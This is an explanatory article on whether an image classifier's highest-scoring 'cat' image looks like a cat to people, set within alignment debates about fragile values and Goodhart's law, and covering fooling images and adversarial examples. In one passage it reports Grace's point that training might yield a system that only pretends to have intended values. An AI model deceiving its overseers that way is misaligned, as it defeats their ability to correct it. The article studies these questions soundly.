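# Does a classifier's most cat-like image look like a cat to people? A test of whether machines and people share concepts

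## Where the question came from and what it asks

The perfect-cat test uses an image classifier, a program trained to score pictures by category. Researchers search for the picture that gets the classifier's highest possible score for "cat", then ask people whether they see a cat in it.

A commenter on a web forum proposed the test in 2019, during an argument about what would happen if an AI learned human values from data, got them slightly wrong, and then pushed the world as far as it could towards the version it had learned. Nobody can run that experiment safely, but a classifier also learns a human concept from examples, and anyone with a copy of one can push its score upward and look at the resulting image.

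### The claim that value is fragile

The worry goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose blog posts of the late 2000s made much of the early case for taking AI risk seriously. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human morality in reliable detail. His best-known example is boredom. A mind that held nearly all human values but lacked our dislike of repetition might find one superb experience and replay it until the end of time. In another example, a mind wants the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, and does not care whether any discovery or friend exists. In a third, a mind makes real discoveries with nobody conscious there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admitted he did not know whether this was possible.

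On this view, value is more like a product than a sum, because if one factor is zero, the size of the others doesn't matter. Yudkowsky claimed that several different omissions would each be fatal, but not that every omission would be.

He also argued that even a very intelligent mind might not notice the mistake. In his view, the human appetite for novelty is one particular product of evolution. Most systems that maximise some quantity would explore only as much as helped to increase it, then repeat the best option found so far, and they would have no reason to count the repetition as an error.

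Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, doubted the argument in a 2019 post called *But exactly how complex and fragile?* She was "not yet convinced that this is world-destroyingly hard". She pointed out that the usual examples involve a person who writes out human values and leaves one out entirely, whereas a system that learns from data probably makes other kinds of mistakes. Forgetting to mention consciousness is like forgetting to say that faces have nostrils, but she guessed that a modern learned model's imperfect concept of a face would mostly meet her standard for "very facelike".

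Grace also thought the examples assumed an AI that takes over the world quickly, with its values frozen at that moment. If AI systems gain influence slowly, people can keep correcting them, and the outcome depends on how quickly people make corrections relative to how quickly the systems gain influence. She considered these empirical questions about the sizes of different effects, and she had not seen much analysis of them.

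### The comment and its reasoning

The post drew a long discussion, including an exchange between John Wentworth and Rohin Shah over whether machines learn human notions of similarity. The perfect-cat proposal is a short comment in that discussion, and it relies on a distinction between two ways a measure can diverge from what it measures.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant made this more precise in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Suppose each state of the world *s* has a true value *G*(*s*), which the decision-maker cannot see, and a proxy value *M*(*s*), which they can. The decision-maker keeps only the states where *M*(*s*) is at least some threshold *c*, so raising *c* makes the selection stricter. A Goodhart effect occurs when this kind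 of optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between *M* and *G*. The paper describes four mechanisms, and the comment uses two of them.

In **extremal Goodhart**, the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not at the proxy's extreme values. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the work, gives an example from basketball. Across the ordinary range of heights, taller people tend to be better at the game. But the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Even if nobody cheats, choosing players purely by height leads, at the extreme, to people for whom the usual link between height and skill does not hold.

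**Adversarial Goodhart** requires a second party with its own aims. Once that party knows which proxy the decision-maker uses, it has a reason to make the proxy high in cases that serve its own aims rather than the decision-maker's. In MIRI's basketball example, hopeful players might lie about their height.

A toy case from Garrabrant shows how the extremal kind can appear after a run of good results. Suppose the proxy *U* and the goal *V* are positively correlated and normally distributed, and no point can lie farther than a distance *R* from the origin. We draw points at random and keep the one with the largest *U*. While the number of draws is modest, adding more improves both *U* and *V*, because the two are correlated. As the number keeps growing, though, the selected point drifts towards the one where *U* equals *R* and *V* equals zero. The correlation is the same as before, but the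 limit on distance now determines which point is selected.

The commenter began from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misjudges them but people see no change of category. For example, a classifier may confidently call a photograph of a cat something else after changes too small for people to notice. Such images prove that the machine's concept and the human concept differ somewhere, perhaps dramatically. However, they involve a person searching for the difference, which makes them resemble adversarial Goodhart. An AI that tries to improve the world according to a flawed idea of the good is seeking the highest score, not searching for flaws, and the commenter classed that as extremal Goodhart. Perhaps only an adversary would be likely to run into the bad cases, "in which case we are fine".

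The commenter called this an "optimistic conjecture" and proposed to test it by looking at the image a machine rates as most cat-like. If that image looks like a cat to people, then by analogy the best possible world by a machine's learned idea of the good should be pretty good by human standards too. For the opposite result, the commenter wrote only an ellipsis. The commenter already suspected that the image would not look like a cat, and quoted a passage saying that the plain version of feature visualisation (making images by optimisation to show what part of a network responds to) produces noise. The commenter also admitted to not knowing enough machine learning to be sure that the passage settled the matter.

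This reasoning has a weakness, because it depends on how likely a search is to reach images the classifier badly misjudges, and that likelihood varies with what the search is looking for. Such images could be extremely rare among photographs, and rare even among random images, but a search for the highest score would still find one if it outscored every real cat. The adversary looks for a high-scoring image that is not a cat, while the maximiser looks only for a high score. Only an experiment can show whether they find the same kind of image, which is a good reason to run the test.

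### The question returns in 2022

Three years later, Grace (2022) made the argument with faces instead of cats. A section of *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* suggests that value may not be fragile. Grace reads Yudkowsky's examples as showing that value does not survive having one of its components set to zero. That is an odd meaning for "fragile", and it implies little about the smaller errors one would expect from a system trained on a lot of data. By the same logic, human faces are fragile, since a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face.

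She then pointed to thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that shows faces generated by a neural network, and printed eight that she had not hand-picked. Almost none of the site's faces have blatant anatomical errors, and she mentioned none without a nose. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. Grace guessed that writing values down this way had seemed closer to the plan in 2009, before deep learning. She found it plausible that an AI that learned her values as well as current systems learn faces would carry them out better than she does.

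She acknowledged ways the distance between learned and human values could grow. Training on a finite set of examples leaves some error, which more data should reduce. Training might also produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, in which case the distance could be almost any size.

Ronny Fernandez, another participant in these debates, asked several people on Twitter what they thought of the post. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied with a few terse points, including "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". Asked what he meant, he granted that AI systems can figure out what a face is, but objected that if you ask them for the "faciest possible thing", it does not look much like a human face. He counted this as one objection among many, and separately mentioned the problem of getting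 an AI to aim at a human concept at all.

So Grace and Soares were talking about different kinds of image. The website shows typical faces, which look good. Soares was asking about the most facelike image, the same question raised in 2019, and he thought the answer was already known. Neither his tweet nor his explanation included an image. The replies soon became an argument about whether "maximally facelike" should refer to the network that generates faces or to one that judges them.

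Another forum user, who later came across the 2019 comment, also thought the answer was known. They had seen pictures with the "maximum possible score for cat" and remembered them mostly as "mutant cats with three faces and five eyes". They asked whether such pictures had something to do with "siren worlds", a name for imagined futures that are bad but that a search has optimised to seem good. The recollection is thin evidence, since the user named no classifier or method. The description is still useful because a creature with three cat faces is plainly neither noise nor a normal cat, so somebody has to decide whether it counts as looking like a cat.

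### What the classifier computes

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers. A common picture size for classifiers is 224 pixels wide and 224 high. Each pixel has three numbers, for the strength of red, green and blue, so the picture has 150,528 numbers. Each is usually a whole number from 0 to 255, so the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits. Nearly all of these pictures look like television static, and only a minute fraction are photographs that anyone has ever taken.

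A classifier is a function from such a list to one score for each category it knows. The function contains a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, often tens of millions of them. The raw score for a category is its **logit**, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A further step called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: raise the constant *e* to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the sum of all of them. Suppose a classifier knows three categories and gives a picture the logits 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox. Then

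p(cat) = exp(5) / (exp(5) + exp(3) + exp(1)) ≈ 0.867

with 0.117 for dog and 0.016 for fox. The probabilities always add up to one, so the figure for cat depends on the logits for dog and fox as well as on its own.

Training sets the network's weights. Engineers collect photographs that people have labelled, often a million or more, and run them through the network in batches. For each photograph they compute a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The computer uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to reduce the penalty, moves all the weights slightly, and takes the next batch. After enough rounds the network labels most new photographs correctly if they resemble the ones it trained on.

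To search for the most cat-like image, the computer reverses this procedure, keeping the weights fixed and changing the picture. It starts from some image, perhaps random static, and calculates whether a small increase in each of the 150,528 numbers would raise or lower the cat score, and by how much. This list of slopes is called the gradient. The computer shifts every number a little in the direction that raises the score, then repeats the calculation on the new picture, typically hundreds of times. This method, called gradient ascent, is like walking uphill in fog, since it leads to the top of a hill but there may be a higher one elsewhere. When people speak of "the" image with the maximum score, they nearly always mean the highest-scoring one their search found.

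The commenter thought of extremal Goodhart because training ties the score to human labels only on photographs, while the search can produce images unlike any photograph. Manheim and Garrabrant compare extremal Goodhart to the statistical problem of predicting outside the sample, and they describe two ways it can happen. The learned rule may be a simplification that works well enough in the region people observed, as when someone fits a simple curve to data and the terms they left out become large farther out. Or the rule may be correct where people observed it, but the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary. They mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can handle.

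For cats, a classifier could take the first route by learning a score that rises with every cat's eye in the picture. This score would separate photographs of single cats from photographs of lorries very well, because a cat shows two eyes at most and a lorry shows none, but the picture with the highest score would be covered in eyes. Real classifiers may or may not have learned anything this crude, and testing them on photographs alone would not necessarily reveal it.

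### Four things the comment left open

The 2019 comment is a few sentences long and includes no method for carrying out the test. Anyone who tries it must first settle four things, all of which affect the answer.

The answer depends partly on which score is maximized. It could be the logit or the probability, and the 2022 dispute shows that some people would rather use a different kind of network altogether. The answer also depends on the search space, the set of pictures the search may consider. If it contains only the photographs in somebody's album, the winner will be a photograph, and almost any decent classifier will pass. If it contains every possible arrangement of pixels, the search can reach images that are far from any photograph. The choice of classifier matters too, since two networks can agree on nearly every photograph and still give their highest scores to very different images.

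The result also depends on what people are asked. An image can pass easily if the question is "Is this a cat or a lorry?" It is harder to pass with "What is this?" and hardest with "Could this be a photograph of a real cat?" An image of an animal with three faces and five eyes would probably pass the first test and fail the last.

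## Choosing which score to maximise

"Most cat-like" has at least four meanings, and a search could end at a different picture for each. It could mean the picture x to which a classifier gives the highest logit for cat, or the one to which it gives the highest probability of cat, P(cat | x). It could also mean the most common kind of cat picture, which is the peak of the density p(x | cat). In ordinary speech, it means something closer to the picture that people would rate as the best example of a cat.

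Bayes' rule connects the probability with the density:

P(cat | x) = p(x | cat) × P(cat) / p(x)

Here P(cat) is the share of cats among all pictures, which does not depend on x, and p(x) measures how common the picture is among all pictures. A picture can therefore have a high probability of being a cat because it is common among cat pictures, or because it is so rare among other pictures that a cat is the only plausible explanation for it. The density depends only on how common the picture is among cat pictures.

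### Logit or probability

A probability cannot exceed 1, and classifiers get close to 1 easily. The log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), compare the probability of cat with that of all other classes combined. At log-odds of 10 the probability is 0.99995, and doubling the log-odds to 20 adds less than 0.00005. In 32-bit arithmetic the probability rounds to exactly 1 at log-odds of about 17, so every picture beyond that point gets the same score. Gradient ascent stalls even before then, because the slope of the probability shrinks towards zero as the probability nears 1. The logit has no upper limit, so it can still distinguish between these pictures.

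The probability can also rise for reasons that have little to do with cats. The earlier example had logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox, which gave P(cat) = 0.867. Suppose a change to the picture lowers all three, to 3 for cat, 0 for dog and −2 for fox. P(cat) rises to 0.946 even though the cat logit falls, because the other two logits fall further. A search for the highest probability might therefore mainly remove anything that resembles a dog.

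Simonyan and colleagues gave this as their reason for maximising the raw score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early paper on picturing what a classifier has learned. They looked for the image *I* with the highest value of

S(*I*) − λ‖*I*‖²

where S is the logit for the chosen category, ‖*I*‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how heavily large pixel values count against the image. They also tried the probability in place of S and reported that the results were not visually prominent. That was a judgement by eye, with no measurement behind it, but it fits the arithmetic.

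*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that softmax preserves the order of the logits, so within one picture, the category with the highest logit also has the highest probability. But a search for the best cat compares one category across many pictures, and the picture with the highest cat logit does not always have the highest cat probability.

The logit has its own defect. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The training penalty depends only on those probabilities, so the labels cannot determine the shared amount, which may vary from picture to picture. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem with a network altered so that the shared amount depends strongly on one corner of its last layer of image features. The network's probabilities did not change, but heat maps of the regions that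 mattered to its logits became badly distorted. The same method could produce two classifiers that give identical probabilities for every possible picture but give their highest cat logits to different pictures. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a contrived case, but the labels don't rule out a milder one.

There is also some sign that a raw cat logit responds to more than cats. *Score-CAM* (2019) presents a method for highlighting the parts of a picture that count towards a category. In one example, the classifier labels a picture of a dog and a cat as a dog. The method highlighted both animals as evidence for "cat" when it used logits, but only the cat when it used probabilities. One picture proves little, but we would expect this result if fur and four legs raise the logits of many animals together.

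Maximising the log-odds avoids both the ceiling and the arbitrary shared amount, which cancels when we compare cat with the other categories. However, the score then depends on the other categories again. This seems unavoidable, since a classifier trained on labels learns only to tell categories apart.

### A cat with one feature

A toy example shows how that affects the maximum. Suppose each picture has only one feature, x, such as how pointed the animal's ears are. Among both cats and non-cats, x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation 1, but the mean is 1 for cats and −1 for non-cats. Half of all pictures show cats.

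Suppose too that the classifier is perfect, in the sense that it gives the true probability of a cat at every x. The log-odds are then the logarithm of the cat density divided by the non-cat density:

log-odds = −(x − 1)²/2 + (x + 1)²/2 = 2x

This is a straight line, so the score keeps rising as ears get more pointed and has no maximum. At x = 1, where cats are most common, P(cat) is 0.881. At x = 5 it is 0.99995, although cats there are about 3,000 times rarer than at x = 1. P(cat) is higher because it depends only on the ratio of cats to non-cats, and at x = 5 non-cats are about 22,000 times rarer than cats. If the scale stopped at 5, the search would stop there too, and the result would depend more on where the scale ends than on anything about cats.

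Now make the cats more alike by giving them a standard deviation of 0.5, and leave the non-cats as they were. The log-odds become

log 2 − 2(x − 1)² + (x + 1)²/2

The slope of this curve is −4(x − 1) + (x + 1), which is zero at x = 5/3. So the score now has a peak, but not at the average cat. The table gives the probability at several values of x, and how common cats at each value are compared with cats at x = 1.

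| x | P(cat), equal spreads | Commonness among cats | P(cat), narrower cats | Commonness among cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.937 | 1 |
| 5/3 | 0.966 | 0.80 | 0.966 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.14 | 0.667 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.0003 | 0.000002 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

The winner at 5/3 is a mild caricature, with ears more pointed than those of about ten cats in eleven. Moving past the average cat raises the score at first, because the gain from being further from the non-cats is larger than the loss from being further from the average cat. Animals and people who learn to tell two things apart can show a similar displacement, which psychologists call peak shift.

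The position of the peak depends on the non-cats as well as the cats. If we move the non-cats' mean from −1 to 3, so that the typical non-cat has more pointed ears than the typical cat, the peak moves to x = 1/3. The cats haven't changed, but the "most cat-like" one now has blunter ears than the average cat.

If the cats vary more than the non-cats, P(cat) can be high even far out on the non-cat side. When the cats have a standard deviation of 2 and the non-cats are back to a mean of −1 with a standard deviation of 1, P(cat) is 0.94 at x = −5. Hardly any animal of either kind has such blunt ears, but most of those that do are cats.

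In all these cases the classifier is perfectly calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the pictures to which it gives a probability of 0.9 really are cats. Its concept contains no mistakes, yet the highest-scoring cat can still be an odd one. An odd-looking winner is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a machine has learned the wrong idea of a cat, because that picture may really be the one least likely to be anything else.

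### What people call a good example

Psychologists have reasons to doubt that people mean the density when they call something a typical cat. *The Rational Basis of Representativeness* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) proposed a formal account in which a good example of a category is one that provides strong evidence for that category compared with the alternatives.

Coin flips show the difference. A fair coin is as likely to produce HHTHT as HHHHH, with a 1 in 32 chance of each, but people tend to call HHTHT more representative of a fair coin. The evidence account can explain this, because a two-headed coin could also produce HHHHH but not HHTHT.

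Abbott, Heller and colleagues tried the idea on photographs in *Testing a Bayesian Measure of Representativeness Using a Large Image Database*. They took 50 labelled categories, such as "coast", from a stock-photo collection and scored each picture by several rules. The evidence rule divided the picture's probability given the rest of its category by its probability in general. The likelihood rule used only the probability given the category, which corresponds to density. A prototype rule measured how close the picture was to the category's most common features, and an exemplar rule added up its similarity to every other member.

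The researchers then paid 500 people, ten for each category, to rate how good an example each picture was on a scale from 1 to 7. The 1,809 pictures were those that the evidence, likelihood or prototype rule had ranked at the top or bottom. The evidence rule's rankings matched people's ratings best, with an average rank correlation of 0.352, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Likelihood reached 0.220, the exemplar rule 0.212 and the prototype rule 0.160. People gave the ten pictures the evidence rule ranked highest an average rating of 5.23, compared with 4.89 for likelihood and 4.76 for the prototype rule. The ten pictures that people rated highest in each category averaged 6.02.

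By Bayes' rule, p(x | cat) / p(x) ranks pictures in the same order as P(cat | x), because the two differ only by the constant factor P(cat). So people's ratings followed the kind of quantity a calibrated classifier estimates more closely than they followed density. On this evidence, a high classifier probability is a reasonable stand-in for "good example", at least when choosing among photographs.

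A correlation of 0.352 is modest, perhaps partly because the scoring rules used only measurements of colour and texture. More importantly, every picture was a real photograph from the collection, so the experiment does not show how people would judge more extreme images. In the one-feature example, the evidence for "cat" grows without limit as x increases, but people seem unlikely to keep preferring ever more pointed ears. Their judgement and the evidence measure presumably diverge somewhere beyond the range of real cats, and a search not limited to real photographs would go there.

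### The "faciest" image

The participants in the 2022 discussion of faces ran into the same ambiguity. The website that Grace had pointed to used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a face. The discriminator scores how much a picture looks like a real training photograph rather than the generator's work. The participants disagreed about which network should define Soares's "faciest possible thing".

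One participant, speaking as a machine-learning researcher, took the phrase to mean the peak of the generator's distribution. The random numbers that go into the generator follow bell curves centred on zero, so their most probable setting is all zeros. The participant posted the image that a well-known face generator produces from that setting, which was an ordinary human face. The participant argued that this reading was the relevant one because people make faces with generators, and hardly anyone makes them by maximising a discriminator's score unless they want something horrifying.

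The other side replied that an AI trying to make the world score well on some quantity will aim for the highest score, not for what is likely under some distribution. Similarly, someone who wants to write a really good essay wants the one that best meets their standard of quality, not the most probable one, so they need a standard that still works when they search hard for whatever satisfies it. A generator can produce thousands of typical faces without containing such a standard. On this reading, the faciest image is the one the discriminator scores highest, and several people expected it to be monstrous. One predicted something at least as strange as the DeepDream pictures, in which amplifying a network's responses covers ordinary scenes with eyes and animal faces, but said they hadn't tried it.

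Whether a future AI would maximise anything in this way is a separate question. But the 2019 proposal was to find the image a machine rates as most cat-like, so it concerns a network that rates images. The normal face at the generator's peak supports Grace's narrower claim that learning from data does not leave out the nose, but it doesn't show what happens when a learned score is maximised.

The generator's peak can also mislead, because a density's peak need not be typical of the things it describes. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, since every tail makes a sequence less likely. But that sequence has a chance of less than one in 10²², and nearly every real run has around 60 heads. Similarly, one participant said that the most probable essay would be a single word or, after a correction for length, the same word over and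 over.

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) found the same effect in images. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. They took partly noisy images and steered the model towards the most probable clean image, instead of letting it finish as usual. The method is approximate, but its images almost always had higher likelihood than normal samples. The results tended to be blank when a lot of noise was left to remove, and were blurry when only a little was left. With a moderate amount, they looked like cartoon drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons.

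Detail seems to lower an image's likelihood. On a set of face photographs, Karczewski and colleagues measured a 97 percent correlation between the model's likelihood estimates and the amount of information in the image, and found that blurring an image made it more likely. A real cat's fur can lie in countless ways, so each arrangement is improbable. A smooth patch has far fewer variants, so each can have a higher density even if real cats never look like that.

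One peak can be a normal face and another a cartoon because the two searches measured density over different things. Setting the generator's inputs to zero finds the peak among lists of random numbers, while the diffusion experiment looked for peaks among pictures. A density's peak can move when we change the scale of measurement. For example, if the logarithm of income follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the peak on the logarithmic scale is at the median income, but the peak on the ordinary scale is at 37 percent of the median. So "the most probable face" has no definite meaning until someone chooses the scale. The ratio of two densities stays the same when the scale changes, because both densities change by the same factor. This is one advantage of using the log-odds rather than density to define "most cat-like".

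The discriminator is an awkward choice for a different reason: it is trained to separate real photographs from the current generator's output. The picture it scores highest is therefore the one least like a generated image, which need not be the one most like a face. If the generator were perfect, the best possible discriminator would give every picture a one-half probability of being real, so no picture would score highest. An ordinary classifier trained to tell faces from other objects comes closer to what Soares seems to have meant, though its highest-scoring picture would still depend on what those other objects were.

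The defender of the generator pointed out that modern image-makers combine both kinds of network, with one keeping the picture realistic and the other pushing it towards the request. An AI might plan the same way, by choosing among realistic plans that also score well. The opponent agreed that this produces good faces, but said that it sacrifices some of the score to keep the result typical. This loses little with faces, which are common in the training pictures. The opponent expected it to lose much more when the best option is unlike anything in the data, and predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would make poor, nightmarish ones even with a face classifier to guide it.

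## Searching freely over pixels

The most literal version of the test maximises only the cat logit, without trying to keep the picture typical. The search can set each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 picture to any value a screen can display.

### The procedure

The method is the gradient ascent described earlier, started from plain grey or random static, with one extra step that keeps the result a legal picture. It helps to rescale the pixel values so that they run from 0 to 1. After each move uphill, the computer clips the picture: any value below 0 becomes 0, and any value above 1 becomes 1. With S for the cat logit, ∇S for its list of slopes and ε for the step size, each round computes

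x(new) = clip(x + ε∇S(x))

The experimenter picks ε by trial and error, since large steps overshoot and small ones take a long time.

The search stops when the score no longer rises, at a local maximum that may not be the highest one. Experimenters therefore repeat it from several starting pictures and keep the best result, but that result only sets a lower limit on the true maximum. Suppose the highest-scoring cat photograph in a collection gets 25 and the search finds a patch of static that gets 60. No photograph in the collection is then the most cat-like image, but the static may not be either, because a clear picture of a cat that the search missed could score 200.

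Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) show the usual result in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*. They started from static and followed the gradient for "bell pepper" in a well-known classifier. The classifier labeled the final image a bell pepper, but people see only fine-grained, garish noise.

### The first searches

The method is older than the classifiers that made it famous. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues used it in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009) to find out what units in the middle of a network respond to. Their networks were tiny by later standards and worked on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural scenes. They began with random pixels, followed the gradient, and after every step rescaled the picture to the average overall magnitude of the training examples.

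Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts for each unit and were surprised to find that most led to roughly the same pattern, with similar final scores. The patterns looked more like pieces of images than whole ones. They also didn't clip pixel values to the legal range, because clipping gave worse results on the digit pictures. That was reasonable for their purpose of getting a readable summary of a unit, but it means some of their maxima had pixel values that no ordinary picture can have.

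*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* moved the search to the class scores of a network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, in 1,000 categories. The search started from the average training picture. It was regularised rather than free, because it penalised large pixel values. Each result seemed to show several aspects of a category at once.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, asked how confident a classifier could be about a picture nobody recognises. They used one network trained on handwritten digits and another, AlexNet, trained on ImageNet.

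Most of the searches used simulated evolution instead of gradients. For each category, the computer stored the picture that had received the highest probability so far. It repeatedly picked a stored picture, altered it at random, and ran the new version through the classifier. If the new version got a higher probability for any category than that category's stored picture, it replaced that picture.

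They encoded the pictures in two ways. In the direct encoding, every pixel had its own numbers, which began as random noise and changed independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network took a pixel's position and returned its colour, so one change to the network could affect the whole picture, and symmetric and repeating patterns arose easily.

| Classifier | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
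|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| Digits | Indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | Indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs that it labelled correctly was 86.7 percent. The direct encoding did badly on ImageNet overall, but for 45 categories it still produced static that the network assigned to the category with at least 99 percent confidence.

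Nguyen and colleagues hoped to evolve recognisable pictures by using a classifier to select them. Users of a website called Picbreeder had already evolved recognisable objects with the same indirect encoding, by choosing the pictures they liked. The encoding could therefore produce recognisable pictures, but the search with the classifier still produced unrecognisable ones. This counts against the optimistic conjecture of 2019, at least for these networks, because the unrecognisable pictures turned up without an adversary looking for them.

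The indirectly encoded pictures did contain some features of their categories. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. The search needed to produce only the features that set a category apart, and it often repeated them. When the researchers removed some of the copies, the network's confidence usually dropped a little, so the repetition had apparently raised it. Many of the pictures make sense once one knows the label, and according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people asked to guess a computer's label for adversarial images do well above chance.

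Cats and dogs were among the hardest categories to produce fooling images for. ImageNet divides them into many breeds, and Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. The network had seen more pictures of cats and dogs than of most things, so it may have learned them better. Or the search may have struggled to raise the score for one breed without also raising the scores for similar breeds, which would then take some of the probability. The second explanation would not apply to a search on the raw logit, which ignores the scores for other breeds, so cats may be no harder than other categories in that kind of search.

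The researchers also ran gradient ascent, starting from the average training picture plus a little noise and stopping when the probability reached 99.99 percent. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. This is the closest of their experiments to the literal test, but 99.99 percent is a log-odds of only 9.2, and the search could presumably have gone much higher if it had continued.

Training the digit network on fooling images did not stop evolution from producing new ones. Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh category, "fooling image", to the training set, filled it with 6,000 evolved pictures, trained a new network, and evolved new pictures to fool it. They repeated this until they had fifteen networks. By then the extra category made up about a quarter of the training set, and the network's median confidence in the newly evolved pictures was still 99.15 percent.

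With ImageNet, the remedy seemed to work. After the researchers added 9,000 fooling images, the median confidence that evolution could reach fell from 88.1 to 11.7 percent. But the new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the fooling category. It had learned to recognise the style of picture that the encoding produces rather than what a starfish is, and a search with another encoding might well have fooled it.

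### Why many small changes add up

A very simple classifier shows how a search can leave recognisable pictures so quickly. Suppose that the cat score is linear, which means that the classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Let n be 150,528, and let the weights have an average size of 0.001, some positive and some negative. Now move every pixel value by 2/255, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Nobody would notice such a change, but the score rises by

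150,528 × 0.001 × 2/255 ≈ 1.2

If the other logits stay the same, that more than triples the odds of "cat". Moving each value up or down at random by the same amount would have far less effect, because the gains and losses would nearly cancel. With weights of equal size, the score would typically change by about 0.003.

A search that is free to go as far as it likes will push every value to its limit. From mid-grey, that is a move of 0.5 for each value:

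150,528 × 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 75

Every value is now 0 or 1, so each pixel is black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan or magenta. For a linear score this is the true maximum, because no single value can contribute more than it already does. The picture shows only which weights are positive. A photograph scores much lower. If its values lie 0.25 from mid-grey on average, and 63 percent of them lie on the side that raises the score, it scores only about 10 more than plain grey.

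The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They tested it on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. The map of which way to shift each pixel did not look related to 3s or 7s, but shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range along that map raised the error rate to 99 percent.

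They also claimed that deep networks are vulnerable because they, too, behave almost linearly. This claim has held up less well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it by measuring where a network's response changes slope. A picture and its altered version lay in different linear regions, and the response was less linear along the harmful direction than along a random one. So the figure of 75 can't be used to predict how a real classifier will respond. But small gains can still add up when the response isn't a straight line, because gradient ascent recalculates all the slopes at every step and can follow a curved path upwards.

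Pictures that a network confidently misjudges can also be common. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit network 10,000 pictures of random noise and counted an error whenever it assigned any digit a probability above one half. The network made this error on 98.35 percent of them, with an average confidence of 92.8 percent. A network trained on small colour photographs did so on 93.4 percent. Most of this noise fell into a few categories, but a single gradient step towards a chosen category produced a fooling image about three times in four. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the regular shapes in the evolved pictures came from the encoding and were not necessary to fool the networks.

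Nguyen and colleagues (2014) gave a related explanation. A classifier only has to divide the space of pictures among its categories, so the region it assigns to "cat" can be far larger than the part that contains cat photographs. As in the one-feature example, a picture deep inside that region can score very highly without being close to any cat photograph.

The network's architecture also affects the picture. Many classifiers slide small filters across the image, moving them two or more pixels at a time, a distance called the stride. With a stride of two, a filter three pixels wide covers pixels 0 to 2, then 2 to 4, then 4 to 6, so it passes over most even-numbered pixels twice and odd-numbered ones once. In two dimensions, some pixels fall under four positions of the filter and others under two or one. The slopes that come back through such a layer therefore tend to be larger on a regular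 grid of pixels, and after hundreds of steps the grid can show up as a fine checked pattern. Nguyen and colleagues add, in their 2019 survey, that pixel-by-pixel changes are hard to coordinate across a whole picture. Adding local detail is an easier way to raise the score than arranging the details into one object.

### How the result differs from an adversarial example

The same slopes can serve a different purpose. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who introduced the term "adversarial example", began with a photograph x that the network labelled correctly and chose a wrong label. They then looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

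minimise ‖r‖, such that the network gives x + r the wrong label and x + r is a legal picture

In this way they made AlexNet label a variety of photographs "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1. The score-maximising image solves another problem:

maximise S(x), such that x is a legal picture

This problem has no original photograph and no penalty for moving away from one. An adversarial example has to cross the boundary into the wrong category but doesn't need a high score there, so real ostriches may well score higher than a photograph altered to be classified as an ostrich. An adversarial example is also a mistake by definition, because people still see the original object, whereas a score-maximising image could turn out to look very much like a cat. If it is unrecognisable and the classifier is confident, it is a fooling image, though most fooling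 images don't maximise any score.

In the linear example, the change of 2/255 gives an adversarial example if it changes the label, and the move from grey to the limits gives the score-maximising image. The same weights determine the direction of both moves, but the second is about 64 times as long. In a real network the slopes change along the way, so we can infer little about where a long search will end from what happens close to photographs.

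### Predictive features that people do not notice

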